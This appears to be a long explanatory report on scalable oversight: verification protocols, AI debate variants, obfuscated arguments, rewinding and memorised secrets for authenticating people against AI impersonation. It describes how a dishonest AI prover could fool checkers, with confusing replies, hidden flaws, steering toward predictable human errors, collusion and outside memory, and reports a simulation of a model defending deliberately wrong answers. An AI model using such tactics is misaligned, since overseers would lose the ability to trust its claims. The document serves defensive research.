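A single exact check of the whole claim has a *q* of zero, but its false acceptance rate can still be as high as the reviewer's error rate. Several weaker checks can do better if each is easy enough. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a claimed product of two 20-by-20 matrices, where the designer will tolerate 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. They compare one exact check with several weaker ones, giving the reviewer the same total effort to spend and the same tool for exact calculation in both designs.

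| Design | Reliability of each check | False acceptance, at most | False rejection, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices directly | 93.8% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | About 99.1% | 3.3% | 8.9% |

Direct multiplication misses the first target, while the five small checks meet both. No other number of rounds meets both targets, because four leave false acceptance at 6.5% and six lower the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims below 90%.

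The reliabilities in this comparison are assumptions. The model makes *c* depend on effort, expertise and the check's "cognitive load", meaning how much a person must read and keep in mind. Zhang and colleagues assign a load of 0.20 to direct multiplication and 0.010 to 0.014 to each small check, without measuring either. Halving the load of direct multiplication to 0.10 lowers its false acceptance and false rejection rates to 3.4% each, so it meets both targets and rejects fewer true claims than the five small checks. Cutting the load by just over a fifth would be enough to meet both targets.

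The assumed gap is somewhat doubtful, because with a tool that calculates exactly, much of the remaining work is comparing numbers. Direct multiplication gives 400 entries to compare. In the paper's version of Freivalds' test, the AI replies in each round with three lists of 20 numbers. Checking these against the tool's results takes 60 comparisons, and comparing two of the lists with each other takes another 20, which makes 400 over five rounds. If a person did them all by eye, the small checks would require as many comparisons as the large one. She could cut this to 100 by ignoring the replies and using only the tool's own results, or to almost none in either design by letting the tool compare.

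In general, splitting a check leaves less effort for each part and adds more chances to fail, so it helps only if the parts are much easier than the whole. In another of the paper's examples, a ninefold increase in the reviewer's total effort raises the longest acceptable review from four rounds to ten, while the shortest stays at two.

### Replies written to confuse

Both guarantees need *c* to hold for every reply a prover might give, after every possible conversation. Zhang and colleagues stress that this includes accurate replies that make the check harder. A dishonest system asked about Lee's two sessions could give one time in local time and the other in UTC, or bury the two entries in a page of others. An average success rate from ordinary reviews doesn't show that *c* holds for replies like these.

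Suppose a designer measures *c* at 0.95 in ordinary conditions, but confusing replies lower it to 0.7. If the checker still accepts after five passes, the false acceptance rate can reach 11.6% instead of 4.0%. The best defence is to limit what the AI can write. The organiser can ask for only two entry numbers, reject any reply in another form, and read the times from her own copy. The protocol already ends the review if a message is malformed or too long.

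A second look gives the AI another chance to influence the result. If the AI knows that a check has failed, it can offer an explanation before the person looks again. The person may also hope that the failure was their own mistake. If they then overlook a fault 20% of the time on the second look, instead of 5%, false acceptance over five rounds rises from 5.0% to 9.2%. The AI should therefore not learn of the failure until the second look is over. If someone else does the second look, they should not know the result of the first. Mixing in a few items that passed is an easy way to arrange this.

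Measuring *c* under such conditions requires tests with the intended checkers. No such measurements exist for this protocol, since the paper's simulations used no human participants. In two of those simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers when the prover only argued for them. It accepted 18 when the prover was also instructed to keep up a convincing defence and told that the verifier was a smaller model, though chance could explain the difference. Haiku chose its own questions and kept no score, so these rates don't estimate *q* or *c* even for an AI verifier.

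Repeating a check improves the result only if true claims pass it more often than false ones. The simulations did not meet this condition when Sonnet defended its own best answers to Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones unchanged. On GPQA, the figures were 67% and 15%.

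## Splitting a large claim into questions a person can answer

Freivalds' test can replace a large multiplication with small checks because every step is arithmetic, but many claims also depend on human judgment. Counting the customer complaints that describe a safety hazard, for example, requires somebody to read each one and decide what counts as a hazard, and nobody can read a million complaints. A second AI system can reduce the person's reading to a single complaint if it can find the first system's mistakes and has a reason to point them out.

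### Following a disagreement to one complaint

Suppose a kettle manufacturer has 16 complaints and asks an AI system, A, how many describe a safety hazard. A says six, and a second system, B, says five. The company's safety officer doesn't want to read all 16, so she has the two systems narrow down their disagreement. A states its running count halfway through the list, and B says which half contains the mistake. They then do the same with that half.

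| Complaints in dispute | A's count before and after them | A's count halfway | B's count halfway | B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 0 and 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 and 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 3 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 11 and 12 |
| 11 and 12 | 4 and 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |

The officer reads complaint 11, which says the kettle takes ten minutes to boil, and decides this is not a safety hazard. The count should have stayed at 4, so A loses.

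Stating a different number halfway would not have hidden A's mistake, because the total is wrong and at least one half must contain a mistake. If A had said 4 instead of 3 after complaint 8, the mistake would have been in the first half. B only has to choose a half with a mistake each time. If A's counts had all been right, B would have ended up disputing a complaint that A had classified correctly, and the officer would have ruled for A.

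Sixteen complaints take four halvings and a million take 20, but the officer makes one judgment either way. The false-pass bound *q* is 15/16 for a single random spot check and falls to zero with B's help, as long as B is honest and competent. Both systems have to go through the whole list and predict what the officer would decide about each complaint, since she settles the dispute.

### Why one prover is not enough for every claim

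*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems take turns making a limited number of short statements, and a person then judges which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The paper showed that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the judge can do very little computing.

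Shamir's 1992 theorem covers the same questions with one prover and no second debater, but its verifier needs an exact description of every step of the computation. The proof turns those steps into polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. This method can't be applied to the officer's decision about complaint 11, because anyone can ask her and write down the answer, but nobody can write out the rule she follows.

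Computer scientists model such a step as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. A proof relativises if it still works when the computation can use any oracle. Shamir's theorem does not relativise, but the debate result does. In the kettle example, the officer only had to make the decision in dispute, and nobody needed to know how she reaches her decisions.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This demand is reasonable for claims that rest on human judgment. It matters less for claims about computations such as a matrix product, where every step has an exact description and a single prover is enough.

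Chen and colleagues object that debate requires both systems to have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them to be truthful. Irving and colleagues themselves say the approach depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question for each setting. If A and B colluded, or shared a misconception about the complaints, B would never dispute the wrong one.

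### Debaters with limited time

The 2018 result assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which no real system has, so an honest system might have the correct answer but lack the time to defend it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this problem for claims that a person could in principle check by reading every step of the reasoning.

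"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that if the full computation takes *T* steps, the honest debater can win with work proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This answers part of the objection about equal abilities, since the honest debater only has to be able to do the computation and doesn't have to match its opponent. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the computation, provided people always give the same answer to the same question.

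Their first protocol works by halving, as in the kettle example. Its drawback is that A has to write down everything the computation is keeping track of at the halfway point. For the complaints this is one number, but for a contract it could be a long draft.

Their second protocol is simpler. A writes out every step, B names one it considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. For the complaints, A would list its 16 decisions and B would say "number 11". This protocol allows cross-examination, in which separate copies of each debater answer questions without communicating. With a language model, this can be as simple as asking again with the earlier messages removed. A copy that hasn't seen those messages can't adjust its answer to fit them. Cross-examination also helps against ambiguity. If A uses "hazard" loosely in one step and strictly in another, a copy that has seen only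 the first step can be asked what the word meant there.

#### People who disagree

People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have A state the probability that a person would say yes at each step. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and it leaves one out, predicting that 75% of people would find such a flaw in it. If B disputes the prediction, a group of human raters answers the question. A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise B wins.

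When B doesn't object, the computation still needs a yes or a no to continue, so the two systems draw one at random. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then they add the two and keep only the fractional part. The result is random if either number is, so neither system can control it alone. The answer is yes if the result is no higher than A's stated probability.

The number of human judgments now depends on *K*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to people's opinions. If the probability that a person answers yes changes by at most a small amount at each step, the probability of the final answer may change by up to *K* times that amount. The number of judgments grows with *K*², so the method saves work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

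A constant number of human judgments, one that doesn't grow with the length of the computation, can still be very large. The published protocol requires 192*d*² log 100 judgments, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. For *K* = 1, that is about 20 million judgments of a single disputed question, because the raters' share has to match A's prediction to within roughly 1/600. A designer could probably use far fewer by tolerating larger errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

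Brown-Cohen and colleagues have people settle disputes only during training, while the systems learn to debate. Once the systems are in use, nobody judges the disputes, and the user trusts A's answer unless B points out a flaw. A designer who wants a person to check each claim would need to keep a human judge in every debate.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate needs a debater that can write out the reasoning in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if one that another AI could judge is short. An obvious solution is to split the claim into a few subclaims, let the opposing debater, B, dispute one, then split that one again, and never write out the undisputed parts.

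In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this approach. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges, and had fixed several weaknesses in the rules. But they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

The standard example uses prime numbers. Suppose A falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. For that to be true, 8,633 must have no divisor from 2 to 92. A splits this into two subclaims: there is no divisor from 2 to 46, and there is none from 47 to 92. B knows that 89 divides 8,633, so it disputes the second subclaim. After a few more splits, a person divides 8,633 by 89 and finds no remainder.

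Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both systems can quickly establish that it is composite without finding a divisor. A claims that it is prime anyway and splits the range of possible divisors in half. One of the two subclaims is false, but B can't tell which. B would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row to win, so it almost certainly ends up disputing a true statement and losing.

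The judge can't correct for this by siding with B whenever B says there must be a flaw somewhere. If the number really were prime, a dishonest B could say the same thing, and the judge couldn't tell whether the argument had a hidden flaw or B was lying.

For prime numbers, B can present the quick test that shows the number is composite, and a debate can check that test step by step. But the example stands for cases where an AI system may have learned from experience that a claim is false without having any short argument that shows it.

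#### Estimating instead of choosing

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), where B estimates the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to say which one is false. A then has to show that one of these estimates is too high or too low.

Suppose A splits the range of possible divisors into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a divisor. B knows that one of these ten subclaims is false but not which one, so it gives each a 90% probability of being true. These probabilities imply one false subclaim on average, which agrees with B's view that the number is composite. A can pick one of the nine true subclaims and object that B's estimate is too low, but that estimate is off by only ten percentage points.

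If A then splits that subclaim into ten smaller ones in the same confusing way, B spreads its remaining doubt over them, and each estimate is off by at most one percentage point. With *q* subclaims at each split (a different *q* from the false-pass bound), the error after two splits is at most 1/*q*². The errors A can object to shrink with each split, so A can no longer win by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it.

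The same rule also makes it harder for an honest A to win. Suppose the number is prime, and a dishonest B gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% probability. Each estimate is again off by only ten points, but together they make the true claim look false. The guarantee for true claims therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when many of its parts are slightly in doubt. An argument that needs all of its thousand steps to be right is not stable. When a stable argument exists, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

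This removes a difficulty with false claims but adds one with true claims. That seems better for safety overall, because failing to confirm some true claims does less damage than confirming false ones. But nobody has shown how many of the claims people care about have stable arguments, and Barnes and Christiano's experiments with human debaters did not test this protocol.

### One prover and random questions

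Chen and colleagues designed protocols that do without B, using a single prover and still allowing human judgments as steps. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such protocol works for every claim.

For example, suppose the kettle manufacturer asks whether the number of safety complaints is odd. Changing the decision on any one complaint changes the answer, so a dishonest prover can make the answer wrong by lying about just one. Without B's help, an officer would have to read nearly all the complaints to find the lie.

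The answers to other questions change only if many judgments are wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 complaints describe hazards, and a dishonest AI claims that at least half do. It has to misreport at least 200 complaints, a fifth of the list, so each random check has at least a 20% chance of finding a false report. The chance of finding none is at most about 11% with ten checks and less than 5% with 14. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judgments change. Their main protocol for such computations requires 2/ε human judgments, or ten if ε is 0.2.

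These are the spot checks from earlier sections, in the favourable case where a false claim must break many requirements. Chen and colleagues add a way to use them when the computation is long and later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the first question in a review might be which complaints involve the heating element, and the next questions might be different ones about those complaints. If the AI could make up its answers as the checker asked for them, it could make the few she sees consistent with each other.

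To prevent this, the AI first computes all the questions and answers and sends the verifier a hash, a short code derived from them. The hash commits the AI to its answers, because finding a different set with the same hash would take too much computing to be feasible. The AI then proves that the whole computation follows from the committed answers, and reveals the few that the verifier draws at random for a person to judge. Everything else needs a trusted device, and the guarantee holds only against an AI with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds against an AI with unlimited computing power, but the number of human judgments it needs grows with the number of stages at which new questions depend on earlier answers.

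Another of their protocols needs only one query to the oracle, provided that a low-degree polynomial can represent the oracle. It would work better with a database as the oracle than with a person, because the verifier evaluates the polynomial at a random point, which almost never corresponds to a question that anyone could read, let alone answer.

#### Restoring the AI to an earlier state

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the hash with rewinding, which is possible only because the prover is a computer program. The verifier saves the AI's complete state after the AI has worked out its answers, then restores that state before asking for each one. The AI always answers as if this were the first question, so it can't adapt its answer to the other questions.

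Guan and colleagues' protocol still requires a robust computation. It draws about 1.8/ε judgments (nine if ε is 0.2) to keep the false acceptance rate to at most one third, and repeating it lowers the rate further. The guarantee doesn't rely on cryptography and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the AI can store information anywhere outside the saved state. A company that runs the model on its own machines can try to prevent this, but someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is happening.

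A small image classifier took the place of a person in a test of the protocol. The classifier sees six pixels of a handwritten digit and guesses the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation shows it many random sets of six pixels from one image and reports whether most of its guesses agree on a given digit. The full computation ranged from 256 guesses to 67 million, but the verifier needed to repeat a median of only 74 to 80 of them for a false acceptance rate of about one in a trillion.

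The number stayed nearly the same because the robustness did. In the median case, about 30% of the guesses had to change to change the result. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images with reasonably clear majorities, and they note that the verifier could have estimated those majorities from about as many random guesses without any prover. The experiment therefore shows that the method runs, but not yet that it saves human effort on a task that needs a prover. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation, although looking up a stored guess is much faster than asking a real model or a person.

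| Protocol | Main assumption | What the person does | Human judgments | What the AI systems must compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, Irving and colleagues | Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Decides who won | One verdict per debate | Unlimited in theory |
| Doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | An honest debater can write out every step | Judges the disputed step | A fixed number if answers never vary, otherwise proportional to *K*² | Slightly more than the full computation, or about *K*² times as much if answers vary |
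| Prover-estimator debate | True claims have stable arguments | Judges questions on the path that the debate follows | Only those on that path | About as much as the opponent |
| Single prover with a hash, Chen and colleagues | The result is ε-robust, and the prover can't break the hash | Judges steps drawn at random | 2/ε | A polynomial of the computation's size |
| Rewinding, Guan and colleagues | The result is ε-robust, and the AI has no outside memory | Judges steps drawn at random | About 1.8/ε per run | In proportion to the computation's size |

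### When people are wrong in a predictable way

Suppose one complaint says a kettle "failed the earth continuity test". This means its metal body could give someone an electric shock, but an officer who doesn't know the term might decide it describes no hazard. If A then leaves the complaint out of its count and B objects, she rules for A. Systems trained to win her approval would learn to predict her mistake and argue for it.

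B could explain the term before the officer decides, which is one advantage of debate over a bare question. But explanation doesn't prevent every mistake, and a low average error rate is little protection against those that remain. If the officer misjudges 1% of ordinary complaints, a dishonest debater can try to steer every dispute towards that 1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among their open problems. Their model covers people whose answers vary at random, but not people who reliably answer certain questions wrongly.

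A partial remedy is to let the critic, B, overrule the person on a small share of questions, ε. A then wins only if its argument holds up no matter which small set of human answers is wrong. If B may overrule one decision out of 16, a claim that there are exactly six hazards can never win, even if it is right, because B can change the count to five or seven. But if there are six hazards, the claim that there are at least four is safe, because B can only lower the count to five. The remedy requires the same kind of robustness as the single-prover protocols, so even true claims that lack it cannot win.

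B must not be able to choose which answers to overrule during the debate, because it would overrule whichever one was about to make it lose. One solution is to save a copy of B after it receives the claim but before the debate begins, and to ask this copy, for each question, whether it would overrule the person. The copy returns to its saved state after every question, as in the rewinding protocol. The designer can test the copy on a random sample of questions to see whether it overrules the person too often. However, B must work out a great deal before the copy is saved, because it doesn't yet have the questions that the debate will reach.

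It is also unclear which questions ε should be a share of. If it is a share of all the questions people normally answer, those that matter for one claim may be so few that B can overrule every one of them, and then even solid claims fail. A dishonest A can also steer the debate towards strange questions that people rarely meet and often get wrong, so their good record on ordinary questions means little. Measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters produce avoids this, but the designer still needs to know the right answers. Without an answer key, the best available comparison is probably with the answers of a team of experts who have much more time.

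### Giving each judge one step

In debate, people judge only one disputed step and rely on the critic to find it. Factored evaluation instead splits an argument into many small questions, gives each one to a different person who sees nothing else, and combines their answers. This doesn't require an honest critic, but nearly all of the people must answer correctly. In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research non-profit, tried this method and found the combined verdict unreliable.

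Small errors can add up when a claim is split into many steps. Suppose an argument has 15 steps, each judge is right 95% of the time, and any wrong judgment makes the verdict wrong. The verdict will be right only 46% of the time. If an honest critic identifies the one step that matters, a single judge can check just that step, and the verdict will be right 95% of the time. Asking three people about each step and taking the majority would raise the 46% to about 90%, but only if their mistakes are independent, and it would take 45 judgments.

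Judges who see only one step also miss errors that arise from combining steps. One judge might accept that a kettle is "safe" because it passed an electrical test, and another might accept that "safe" products need no warning label. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they lead to the conclusion that the kettle needs no warning about boiling water, because "safe" means something different in each step. Showing each judge more context would help, but it would make every judgment slower and harder. Only experiments can show how often human judges reach the right verdict in actual debates.

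### Two roles for the person

In these protocols, the person is usually an oracle, meaning that their answer is right by definition. If the manufacturer wants to know how many complaints its safety officer would consider hazards, her decision that slow boiling isn't a hazard can't be wrong. If two officers disagree, the AI has to predict that disagreement too, as in the caffeine example.

In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, each check the person carries out has a right answer, whether or not she finds it. For example, Lee's two sessions overlap even if the organiser misreads the times. If the person and a colleague disagree about a check, at least one of them has made a mistake. The person's reliability, *c*, limits what the protocol can achieve.

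The same question can belong to either role, depending on what the claim is about. Our officer is an oracle if the claim is that she would call a complaint a hazard, but if the claim is that the complaint meets the definition in the safety standard, she is applying a rule and may get it wrong. A designer can tell the two roles apart by asking whether any evidence could show that her answer was wrong. If it could, a proof that treats her as an oracle shows only that the AI's claim agrees with what she would have said.

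Treating a fallible checker as an oracle also makes a protocol reject far more true claims than its proof suggests. Guan and colleagues' protocol rejects a claim as soon as one drawn answer differs from the oracle's. With about 76 draws and a person who errs on 5% of them, a true claim would pass only 2% of the time. If the designer accepts a 5% false acceptance rate instead of one in a trillion, nine draws are enough at the same robustness, and 63% of true claims would pass. Having the person check again after each mismatch would raise that to about 98%, if the person's mistakes are independent, but would require a tenth draw.

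## Memorising a secret that the AI does not know

The clerk who receives a payment request needs a memorised secret, because an AI system could imitate the finance director's writing, and perhaps his voice on the telephone. Two colleagues who want to recognise each other on a call also need one. A secret would not improve the conference organiser's check, which relies only on a random draw.

People could write the secret down, but anyone who photographs the paper then has it too. Blocki and colleagues say that human memory is private, unlike reliable stores such as notes and computer files, but that people forget what they don't rehearse.

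The clerk must also know the secret to check the reply. A correct reply therefore convinces her but proves nothing to an auditor, because she could have worked it out herself. If she also relies on memory, the check fails when either of them forgets. If each independently has an 88% chance of remembering, both remember only 77% of the time.

According to *Towards Reliable Storage of 56-bit Secrets in Human Memory* (Bonneau and Schechter, 2014), Roman soldiers memorised a new watchword every night, and by the Second World War armies used a challenge, a sign and a countersign that changed daily. A watchword shows only that the speaker belongs to the army, so the clerk needs a secret that she shares with the director alone.

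### Measuring a secret in bits

A secret drawn at random from *N* equally likely possibilities holds log₂ *N* bits. A coin toss holds one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. A random digit holds 3.32 bits, so a list that assigns one to each of the 26 letters holds 26 × 3.32, or about 86 bits. A random ordering of the ten digits holds less than ten random digits would, because no digit can appear twice. It has 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possibilities, or about 22 bits.

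The last column below uses Bonneau and Schechter's figure of ten million guesses a second for one ordinary processor.

| Random secret | Possibilities | Bits | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 13 | 0.001 seconds |
| Ordering of the ten digits | 3.6 million | 22 | 0.4 seconds |
| Six words from a list of 676, or 12 letters | 95 million billion | 56 | 300 years |
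| A digit for each of 26 letters | 10²⁶ | 86 | 300 billion years |

These times matter only if the AI system can test its guesses privately, for example against replies it has overheard. With 10,000 processors, it would try every 56-bit secret in 11 days. It may not have to try them all, since some rules for computing replies reveal parts of the secret. If it has to put each guess to the clerk, and she allows only one, even a four-digit code stops it 9,999 times out of 10,000. However, a large secret doesn't make a short reply harder to guess. An impostor who has to supply a single digit is right one time in ten, however large the director's secret is.

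Secrets that people choose themselves are much weaker than their length suggests. Bonneau and Schechter estimate from leaked website passwords that between 1 in 256 and 1 in 64 users choose the most common password. An attacker who knows which passwords are popular can guess half of users' passwords with about as much work as guessing a random 20-bit secret, which is less work than guessing a random ordering of ten digits.

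### What people remember after a few weeks

Bonneau and Schechter tested whether ordinary people can learn a 56-bit secret. They paid crowd workers to log in to a website 90 times in up to 15 days, supposedly for a study of attention. After entering their own password, 182 of the workers also had to type a code of four letters or two words that appeared on the screen. The delay before the code appeared grew by a third of a second with each login, up to ten seconds, so workers could save time by typing it from memory. Anyone who typed it from memory three times in a row was given four more letters or two more words, until the code had 12 letters or six words.

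The workers typed the whole code from memory after a median of 36 logins. Learning it added less than 12 minutes in total, spread over about ten days. At least three days after the last login, 98 of the 112 workers who took a test (88%) recalled the code exactly. About 16 days later, only 61 of 104 (59%) did. Workers recalled words slightly better than letters, but chance could explain the difference.

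Those percentages leave out the people who dropped out. Of the 182 people who began, 135 finished the logins. The researchers confirmed exact recall for 54% of all 182 at the first test and 34% at the second, although some of those who left may also have remembered. Twenty-one people with a code quit after two or three sessions, while nobody in a group without codes quit that early. Four others later admitted hiding their progress to avoid being given more to learn.

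About three quarters of the people who failed the second test still had at least one of the three parts right. But all 13 people who took the second test after failing the first failed again, so people are unlikely to fix their mistakes if the test doesn't correct them.

Linking the words in a story makes them easier to learn and remember. Das, Hong and Schechter (2016), in *Testing Computer-Aided Mnemonics and Feedback for Fast Memorization of High-Value Secrets*, gave people six random nouns and asked some participants to write two sentences, each linking three of the nouns in order. This story group needed a median of 7.5 sessions to learn the words, compared with 12 for a group that learned by repetition. After two weeks without use, 84% of the story group and 65% of the repetition group recalled their words, allowing for one swap of neighbouring words. Of the 13 people in the story group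 who couldn't recall everything exactly, 12 recovered their words when shown their own sentences with the nouns blanked out. It would be unwise to leave those sentences where an AI could read them, though, because a language model could probably guess the missing nouns.

Blocki, Komanduri and colleagues (2014), in *Spaced Repetition and Mnemonics Enable Recall of Multiple Strong Passwords*, followed people for longer. Each participant picked a famous person, and a computer added a random action and object to make a story, such as Darth Vader bribing a roach on a lily pad. Each story holds about 13 bits. On the most successful schedule, 83 people learned four stories and had ten tests over 158 days. Of the 44 who took the last test, 36 had never failed a test.

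The tests were easier than recalling a secret from nothing. Participants saw the person and the scene, could browse the lists of actions and objects, and had three guesses at each pair. Even so, the results point to three causes of forgetting:

- **A long wait before the first test.** On the most successful schedule, 14% of those who returned after 12 hours had already forgotten something. Of those who passed that test, 89% passed all the later ones.
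- **Too much at once.** On another schedule, everyone with one story who kept returning passed every test up to day 128. The estimated share was 90% with two stories and about 53% with four.
- **Long gaps later on.** Among the people with four stories on that second schedule, 25 who had passed every test up to day 64 came back on day 128, and only 17 of them still remembered everything.

A map from letters to symbols is closer to what the director would need, but the evidence that people can remember one is less encouraging. Samadi and colleagues had 32 crowd workers learn a random consonant for each of the first 20 letters of the alphabet, which amounts to about 88 bits. The workers made up a linking word for each pair ("aqua" for A and Q) and spent a median of 13 minutes memorising. On day 4, only 31% could write down at least 18 of the 20 pairs, and 22% remembered fewer than 12. Someone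 who knows 18 pairs can answer a challenge of five different random letters 55% of the time, and someone who knows 12 can answer it 5% of the time.

None of these studies involved an AI system. They also required people to type their secrets into a website, which the director must not do if the AI might be able to read what he types. He can use the same learning methods on paper.

### The rehearsal schedule

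Spaced rehearsal means recalling something at growing intervals instead of many times in a row. Following research by Woźniak and Gorzelańczyk, Blum and Vempala schedule each rehearsal about twice as long after the learning session as the one before. They suggest 21 one-minute rehearsals, from one hour after learning to 64 years after, with 15 in the first year.

Blocki, Komanduri and colleagues' most successful schedule started after 12 hours and made each gap about one and a half times as long as the last. The table shows both schedules for someone who learns a secret at 7 am on 4 January 2027. The last two dates in the right-hand column continue the pattern beyond the 158 days the researchers tested.

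| Rehearsal | Doubling rule | Gaps growing by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 January, 8 am | 4 January, 7 pm |
| 2 | 4 January, 9 am | 6 January |
| 3 | 4 January, 11 am | 8 January |
| 4 | 4 January, 3 pm | 12 January |
| 5 | 4 January, 11 pm | 18 January |
| 6 | 5 January | 28 January |
| 7 | 6 January | 13 February |
| 8 | 8 January | 9 March |
| 9 | 11 January | 15 April |
| 10 | 18 January | 10 June |
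| 11 | 4 February | 2 September |
| 12 | 4 March | 6 January 2028 |
| 13 | 4 May | |
| 14 | 4 September | |
| 15 | 4 January 2028 | |

The doubling rule is probably better on the first day, when people forget most, but its later gaps look risky. It leaves four months between May and September, and a third of the people with four stories in the example above forgot something in a gap of two months. Woźniak and Gorzelańczyk themselves varied how fast the gaps grew, from 1.5 times for difficult words to 4 times for easy ones, and their students could look up a word they had forgotten. A sensible compromise is to follow the doubling rule for the first two weeks and then rehearse at least once a month. The extra rehearsals take only a few minutes a year.

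### Secrets that rehearse themselves

A person rehearses a secret each time they use it. Blum and Vempala call a design self-rehearsing if ordinary use exercises every instruction and every part of the secret often enough that the person needs no further practice.

Suppose the clerk challenges the director once a week with five different letters drawn at random. Each letter comes up about once in five weeks, but after ten weeks about three of the 26 will not have come up. Using words as challenges would leave more letters unused, since some letters are rare. The six letters from U to Z make up only about 8% of ordinary text, which is why Samadi and colleagues left them out of their map. The clerk can keep a list of the letters she has used, which reveals nothing about the secret, and the director can practise the missing ones in private.

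Blocki, Komanduri and colleagues estimated how many extra rehearsals people would need to remember four stories for life if they used them to build passwords for 14 accounts. Someone who visits five accounts daily, five weekly and four monthly would need about three. Someone who visits two weekly and twelve monthly would need about 30.

People don't rehearse an emergency secret by using it, so they have to schedule every rehearsal. The secret should also be small. One random action and object is a reasonable choice, since the people who learned a single story still remembered it after a two-month gap. An impostor would have about a 1 in 8,700 chance of guessing it in one try. The owners should replace the secret after its first use, because anyone listening will have heard it.

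### Is two hours enough?

Blum and Vempala allow a person at most two hours in total to generate a secret, memorise it along with the instructions, and rehearse it over a lifetime. They estimate that memorising a map from letters to digits takes 30 minutes of concentrated learning. Adding 21 one-minute rehearsals brings the total to 51 minutes.

The studies suggest that two hours is enough to learn a secret of 50 or 60 bits, but not that it is enough to remember an 86-bit map long term. Samadi and colleagues' workers spent less than half of the 30 minutes memorising, so their poor recall doesn't refute the estimate. Blocki and colleagues, whose password scheme uses a memorised map from pictures to digits, expect a motivated person to learn the map in "a few hours", though they didn't test this. The longest of these experiments lasted 158 days, so none of them tested the promise of lifelong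 memory. A designer should allow more than two hours for the full map, or choose a smaller secret.

### From the first draw to the replacement

The director and the clerk can combine these findings as follows.

1. **Draw the secret at random.** Throw a ten-sided die for each letter, or pull ten numbered slips from a bag for an ordering, away from cameras and microphones. Keep the result even if it looks odd. Don't ask the AI system for it.
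2. **Share it in person.** Each of them takes one paper copy and doesn't type it, photograph it or read it aloud.
3. **Make up the memory aid afterwards.** People who choose a secret and a memory aid together tend to pick famous phrases, which are easy to guess.
4. **Learn it in parts.** Take four or five letters at a time, and add more after recalling them correctly three times in a row. Try to recall each item before looking, and correct every mistake at once.
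5. **Wait at least 12 hours before using it.** Until both can recall every item after that wait, they should confirm payments in another way, such as face to face.
6. **Destroy the copies or lock them away.** A sealed copy in a safe lets them recover a forgotten item, but somebody could steal it.
7. **Rehearse on fixed dates.** Test the items in random order, and record the date and the number of mistakes but not the secret itself.

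The first sign that a person is forgetting the secret is usually hesitation over particular items. Later the person needs a second try, wants to look at the paper, or gets the same item wrong in two rehearsals. The clerk can't tell from a wrong reply whether the director has forgotten a digit or an impostor is guessing, so she should reject it and confirm the payment another way. If she accepts replies that are nearly right, an impostor's guess is more likely to succeed.

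Someone who forgets one item should relearn it rather than replace the whole secret. Blocki, Komanduri and colleagues argue against replacing strong passwords at regular intervals, because people forget most in the first days of learning a new password and are tempted to make only a small change to the old one. Armies could change a watchword every day because it was only a word or two. The director and the clerk should replace the whole secret if either of them may have exposed it, if mistakes keep coming back after relearning, or if an eavesdropper may have heard more replies than the rule for computing them can withstand. Unless the old secret has been exposed, they can keep using it until both have learned the new one.

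## Answering challenges from a memorised secret

The director and the clerk have both memorised a digit for each of the 26 letters. To answer her challenge, he needs a mental keyed function, a rule for combining the challenge with his secret to produce a reply without writing anything down. The AI system that carries their messages can read every challenge and reply and do any amount of arithmetic on them. If it works out enough of the secret, it can answer her next challenge itself.

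### What an observer learns from each reply

In the examples below, each letter again stands for the last digit of its place in the alphabet (A is 1, G is 7, M is 3).

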